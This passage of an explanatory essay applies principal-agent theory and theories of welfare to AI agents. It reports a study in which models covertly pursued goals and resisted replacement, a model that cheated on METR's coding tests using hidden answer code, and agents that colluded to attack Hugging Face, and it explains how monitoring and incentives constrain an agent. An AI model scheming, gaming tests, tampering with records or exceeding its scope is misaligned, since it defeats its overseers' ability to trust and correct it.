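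*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 400 scenarios, whereas earlier studies of this kind used a few dozen at most. Each model had an ordinary task, and some versions added a long-term goal or a warning that the model would be replaced if it made no progress. Adding an explicit long-term goal caused the largest increase in how often models secretly pursued something other than their task. Pressure such as the threat of replacement often led models to reason about acting covertly without doing so.

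These results fit the view that goals matter more than any general wish to survive, but they don't show that models work out for themselves that survival would serve their goals. Self-preservation was one of the long-term goals in the scenarios, so some models that tried to protect themselves were pursuing a goal they had been given. Ruan and colleagues also kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already acted covertly, so the results don't measure how common such behavior is in ordinary use. Some of the models they tested, such as OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, were well behind the leading models of 2026.

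Still, models sometimes acted covertly even without a long-term goal, a threat or any hint that they should. This is some evidence against Heylighen's view that learning from human writing makes unethical steps highly improbable.

### Does a machine with goals have interests?

Whether an AI system has any welfare to protect is a separate and disputed question. Heylighen argues that current systems have no feelings and can't suffer. Living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, and he thinks feelings depend on having a body that is vulnerable in this way. A language model does nothing between one prompt and the next. If a user seems to upset it, the only trace is in the text of that conversation. But Heylighen acknowledges that a growing number of people suspect chatbots are conscious, including, apparently, the biologist Richard Dawkins.

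If welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, an AI system has interests only if it can feel. On a desire theory, it might have interests without feeling anything if its goals count as desires. Heathwood's version would also require the system to be attracted to those goals.

Suppose that the tree-planting robot does have desires. On the simplest desire theory, every new tree is good for it, even one that grows after the dealer has crushed the robot. So giving itself up for the new machine was the best option for it, just as hiding was when there was no new machine. But if only self-regarding desires count, the robot has no interests, because its one desire is about a hillside. With no new machine on offer, it would hide from its owner whichever theory is true, so a machine's attempts to survive are poor evidence that survival is good for it.

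## Judging an agent whose goals differ from its operator's interests

The tree-planting robot made no mistake by the standard of its own goal when it hid from its owner, since hiding was its best chance of getting trees planted. The owner might call it irrational, but his objection is that its goal differs from his. Making the robot better at reasoning would not help him and might make it better at hiding.

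### Five questions about a guesthouse

Suppose Lena owns a guesthouse, and an AI agent handles the bookings, the messages to guests and a small budget for improvements. Lena is its operator, the person it is supposed to act for. In spring she tells it to raise the average review from 4.2 stars to 4.6 by the end of the season. She hopes better reviews will fill the house. In autumn she complains that the agent is irrational. The table shows five problems she might have with it.

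| Question | What might have gone wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| What is the agent aiming at? | Lena can't tell whether it is after satisfied guests or just a high number on her screen | Seeing what it does when the two aims require different acts |
| How well does it pursue its aim? | It wants satisfied guests, but it spends the budget on flowers when most of them complain about cold showers | Better information, or a more capable agent |
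| Does its aim match her instructions? | It wants a high number on her screen, so it writes fake reviews | Changing its aim, or limiting what it can do |
| Do her instructions match what she wants? | It turns families away because they give lower ratings | Better instructions |
| Is what she wants good for her? | It fills the house, as she hoped, and she collapses from overwork | Advice, and perhaps a change of plan |

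On the instrumental theory, an agent's rationality depends only on how well it pursues its aim. So only the agent that buys flowers might be irrational, and on the subjective version of the theory even that agent is not irrational if it had good reason to think guests wanted flowers.

The agent that turns families away does exactly what Lena asked, so training it to follow instructions more closely would not change its behavior. Suppose half of her guests are families, who give 3.8 stars on average, and half are couples, who give 4.6, so her overall average is 4.2. If the agent accepts only couples, the average rises to 4.6, but half the rooms are empty.

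Better instructions may be hard to write. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user presumably doesn't want the agent to break the law or sell dangerous goods, but has not said so. Lena could add a rule about families, but the agent might then turn away people who have left harsh reviews elsewhere.

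The wrong remedy can also make things worse. If Lena replaces the agent that writes fake reviews with a more capable one that has the same aim, the fakes will be more convincing. She therefore needs to know the agent's aim before she tries a fix. She could remove the screen and see whether the agent still has the showers repaired, much as Frank learned what Suzie wanted once she had her own concert tickets.

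None of the five questions is about what is good for the agent. If Lena employed a human manager, she would also want to know what is good for him, because it would help her guess where his aims might differ from hers and what she could offer him.

### Agents who want to be paid

When an agent's goals differ from its operator's interests, economists call this a principal-agent problem. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and lets the agent make some of the decisions. If both maximize their own utility, the agent will probably not always do what is best for the principal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) compares this to the problem of giving an AI system the right objective.

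Their main example is a manager who runs a company that other people partly own. Suppose a founder would like a grander office, which would cost his company $10,000 more than it would bring in. He would pay up to $7,000 for it himself. If he owns the whole company, the office costs him $10,000, so he doesn't buy it. If he sells 40% of the shares, it costs him only $6,000, so he buys it, and the other owners lose $4,000.

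Buyers who expect this will pay $4,000 less for their shares. The founder then bears the whole $10,000, through a lower sale price and a lower value for the shares he keeps, and gets an office worth $7,000 to him. He would be $3,000 better off if he could convince the buyers that he won't buy the office. He loses because nobody can rely on him, like the man stranded in Parfit's desert.

Jensen and Meckling discuss several remedies:

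- The owners can give the manager incentives. If the founder had to keep 80% of the shares, the office would cost him $8,000, and he would not buy it.
- The owners can monitor him, for example with budget limits and audits.
- The manager can bind himself, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding. The founder would gain from paying a lawyer $1,000 to write a contract that forbids him to buy the office.

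These measures cost money and rarely work perfectly. Jensen and Meckling use the term "residual loss" for what the principal still loses. They suspect that most of it comes from managers who avoid the trouble of looking for profitable new ventures, rather than from spending on grand offices.

The founder in this example is selfish, but a conflict doesn't require selfishness. Jensen and Meckling list gifts to charity among the things a manager may spend too much on. If Kravinsky had diverted $10,000 of the company's money to a hospital, the other owners would have lost just as much. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) summarizes Jensen's central idea as the claim that people pursue their own objectives and so have different interests, though strictly it follows only that they have different objectives.

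Self-interest matters more to the choice of remedy. Owners can motivate almost any manager with money, because almost everyone has a use for it. Even an altruist like Kravinsky could have given a bonus away.

### Which remedies work on a machine?

Lena can motivate her agent with a tenth of the profits only if the money would serve its goal. An agent that wants satisfied guests might work for a larger repair budget. One that wants a high score on the screen might also work for money it could spend on fake reviews.

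Threats work in the same way. Suppose the agent wants as many five-star reviews as possible on the screen by the end of the season. It can get 200 honestly or 300 by adding fakes. Lena has a probability q of noticing the fakes, and if she does, she will delete every review. The expected number of reviews from cheating is then 300 × (1 − q), which is less than 200 if q is greater than 1/3. So she can deter the agent by checking often enough. But a $10,000 fine, paid from an account the agent had no use for, wouldn't deter it even if she caught it every time.

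Threatening to switch the agent off would also work only if the shutdown would affect the reviews. The agent would have no reason to behave if the shutdown were set for the day after the season ends. Threatening to switch it off in July would give it a reason to behave, but also a reason to avoid being switched off. In Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment, the prospect of replacement was enough to make some models act harmfully.

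Jensen argues in *Self-Interest, Altruism, Incentives, & Agency Theory* that all purposeful action is a response to incentives, and that money is not always the best one. If an incentive is anything that bears on an agent's goals, this also applies to machines. But it gives Lena little practical help. She could safely guess that a human manager would like a raise, but she has to know the machine's goals before she can tell what would be an incentive for it.

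*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes an agent that economic incentives do affect. It values the company's expected profit, but it also values a score that it gets from work nobody authorized. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The agent has 100 hours of computing time and spends b of them on the unauthorized work. Each hour of useful work earns a profit of p, and the agent maximizes

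p(100 − b) + 20 ln b

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly as b grows. The best choice is b = 20/p. If p is 1, the agent diverts 20 hours, and if p doubles, it diverts 10. Higher profits make it work harder for the company although it never receives any of the money. This happens only because profit is one of its goals.

An operator can also lose out when there is no conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that nobody can write down an objective completely, and that an agent may act on information its principal would have rejected, such as claims on a seller's website. Incentive pay can't solve these problems, since the agent isn't pursuing anything for itself. That leaves monitoring and bonding, which here mean human review of the agent's actions and built-in limits on what it can do. Both have drawbacks. If Lena lets the agent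 do more without asking her, she spends less time checking, but more can go wrong.

The founder pays for the bonding contract because he gains from being trustworthy. Lena's agent may have no such reason to bind itself, so she or its developer has to impose the limits and pay for them.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the economic principal-agent model fits AI agents because they can have goals that differ from the principal's and information that the principal lacks. That is correct, and it is why monitoring still makes sense. The paper adds that developers can't rely only on the reward signals they use in training, which have not stopped models from acquiring goals such as self-preservation. These rewards are scores that developers use to change how a model behaves, so training with them is more like shaping an employee's character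 than paying a salary. But not every remedy from the economic model carries over to AI agents. Kolt doubts that even monitoring will be enough when agents work too fast for people to follow and make decisions that nobody can interpret.

### When a model cheats on a test

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

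GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model found hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. For comparison, the table includes an imaginary model that solves four out of ten tasks without cheating, passes four by cheating and fails two.

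| How cheating counts | Success rate of the imaginary model | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 4/10 = 40% | About 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40) |
| Not at all, because METR discards those attempts | 4/6 ≈ 67% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | 8/10 = 80% | More than 270 hours |

The time horizon varies far more than the imaginary model's success rate because it depends on the task length at which success falls to half. If a model passes most of the longest tasks by any means, that length is beyond anything METR has tested. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

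The numbers differ because they measure success at different goals. METR wanted the model to solve each task within the rules, so by that standard an attempt that breaks them fails, even though it succeeds if the goal is to pass by any means. We have to specify what an agent wants before we can say how good it is at getting it, or how rational it is on the instrumental theory.

We can't conclude that 11.3 hours measures the model's success at METR's goal and 270 hours its success at its own. Suppose a student steals the answers to a chemistry exam and gets 95%. Her grade doesn't show how much chemistry she knows, but neither would a zero for cheating, since she might have passed honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it cheated, so 11.3 hours may be too low an estimate of its ability. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often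 models cheat, so the model may not have had a stable goal of passing by any means.

METR wanted to know how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, but the model's aims made this hard to determine. METR had to rely on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

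### What were the OpenAI agents after?

A month later, agents in another test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given a set of computer-security tasks to tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) looked into why the agents did this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

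Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject correct answers obtained by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could already have got perfect scores without attacking anyone.

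So if the agents' goal was to pass, the attack made some sense given what they believed but none given the facts, like mixing a drink from a bottle that turns out to contain petrol. Better information about the scorer would have removed their reason for this attack, but they would still have been trying to pass by cheating.

Clearer instructions would probably not have been enough either. OpenAI's instructions already said that agents had to complete the task in one particular way, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One of them also wrote that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and it decided to continue. At least one other refused to join. The operator could have avoided some of the trouble by not setting impossible tasks, because such tasks gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

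Agents often shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to get information for the others. Assuming that each agent cared only about its own score would therefore have led to some bad predictions. One agent described its own utility as perhaps "already near zero" and concluded that it was rational to sacrifice itself. If that was right, it had little or nothing to give up. It also isn't clear that these agents were altruistic, because OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in some situations, and they may have treated requests from the others as instructions.

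There are also several reasons for caution about the main finding. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they used AI agents to analyze most of them. Among 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, the analysis found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so most must have had both motives. It classified the scorer as the main motive in about 60% of cases and solutions or records in about 30%, but Wijk and colleagues think the two were often hard to tell apart, and they didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, was also one of the models in the attack and tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing. Some agents had also tampered with their own records, although Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious cases.

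Even with perfect records, an agent's written reasoning might not be what caused it to act. People also sincerely give wrong explanations of their own behavior. Behavior alone usually fits more than one goal. An agent that attacked Hugging Face might have been trying to pass its task, to help its peers or just to see what it could find. The analysis detected this last motive in 44 of the 100 agents.

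Batson's method would help here. Researchers could, for example, tell some agents that they had already passed and see whether they kept attacking. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try anything like this with the main model in the attack because they couldn't run that model. Their finding is good evidence that most of the agents were interested in the scorer at the time, but much weaker evidence about their final goals. The agents may have sought a passing score as a means to something else, or out of a habit from training that would not appear elsewhere.

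In its June report, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR added that a future model that misbehaved much less might have better aims, or might have learned to hide its aims.

### Preferences or welfare?

Suppose Lena's agent has the right aim and understands her perfectly. She wants a full house all summer, but the agent knows from her messages that her doctor has told her to rest. It could serve her preferences by filling the house, or her welfare by keeping some rooms empty.

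AI developers often say they aim to make systems that act on people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that "preferences" can mean several things. Welfare preferences are about what would be good for oneself, without considering other people. All-things-considered preferences also include moral and social concerns. Elicited preferences are what people express when a developer asks them to compare or rate things. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a program that writes copyrighted stories, but some of them might also think, all things considered, that nobody should offer one.

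Developers who train language models on human feedback ask people to compare answers, then train the model to give the kind of answers those people rate higher. But raters usually judge whether an answer is truthful, harmless or helpful, not whether they want it for themselves. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, such training therefore teaches a model standards for good answers, although developers describe it as matching people's preferences. A model could meet these standards very well and still not help with Lena's problem.

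One compromise is to serve the preferences that people would have if they were better informed. If Lena thinks she needs a full house to repay a loan, and the agent can see from her accounts that two-thirds full would be enough, it should tell her. She may then decide to close for a few weeks. This serves both her preferences and her welfare, since she was mistaken about what she needed.

But she may know the facts and still want a full house. Perhaps she wants to leave a thriving business to her niece and cares more about that than about her health. An agent that puts her welfare first would have to overrule her, and it would also need a theory of welfare. The summer might be bad for her according to hedonism but good for her according to the simplest desire theory. Whichever theory the developer chose would apply to every user, including those who reject it.

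The main objection to such an agent is that it would be paternalistic, treating competent adults as if they couldn't be trusted to run their own lives. If Kravinsky had asked an AI assistant to find a hospital that would let him donate a kidney to a stranger, an assistant that served his welfare might have refused. It might have been right that the donation would be bad for him, but he knew the risks and wasn't trying to do what was best for himself. It would also be a mistake for an assistant to serve only people's welfare preferences, since Kravinsky's left out what he cared about most.

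Defenders of welfare can answer that a person's preferences don't always make clear what an assistant should do. Suppose a gambler asks his assistant in the morning to keep him off betting sites, then asks it at midnight to open one. An assistant that always serves his current preferences will open the site. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that optimizing for current preferences could lead a system to manipulate them, presumably because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. They also doubt that adding up a person's preferences at different times avoids the problem, because someone has to decide how to weight each time, as in the dispute about the woman and her pension.

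These are good objections to serving whatever someone wants at the moment, but they don't show that an assistant should follow its own view of what is good for people. When the gambler asks for the block, the assistant can ask him what it should do if he changes his mind at midnight. If he tells it to keep the site closed and it does, it is enforcing a rule he made for himself. That is much less paternalistic than imposing the block without asking, though he may disagree at the time.

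Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant instead of maximizing anything. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what people want. It helps them make informed choices without trying to run their lives, but it considers their deeper values as well as their latest request. It can also refuse to harm others. If Lena herself asked for fake reviews, it could decline for her guests' sake. That wouldn't be paternalistic, because it wouldn't be refusing for her own good.

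On this view, Lena's agent should tell her what a full summer might do to her health, suggest some weeks when she could close, and fill the house if she still wants it to. The ideal gives less guidance on how often the agent should repeat the warning, or whether any danger to Lena alone would be serious enough for it to refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a final answer, and think society should decide on the standards together.

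Whatever the standards are, the agent has a strong reason not to keep rooms empty in secret. Lena can't read its aims directly, so if she found that it had been turning guests away, she couldn't easily tell whether it was protecting her health or pushing up her ratings.
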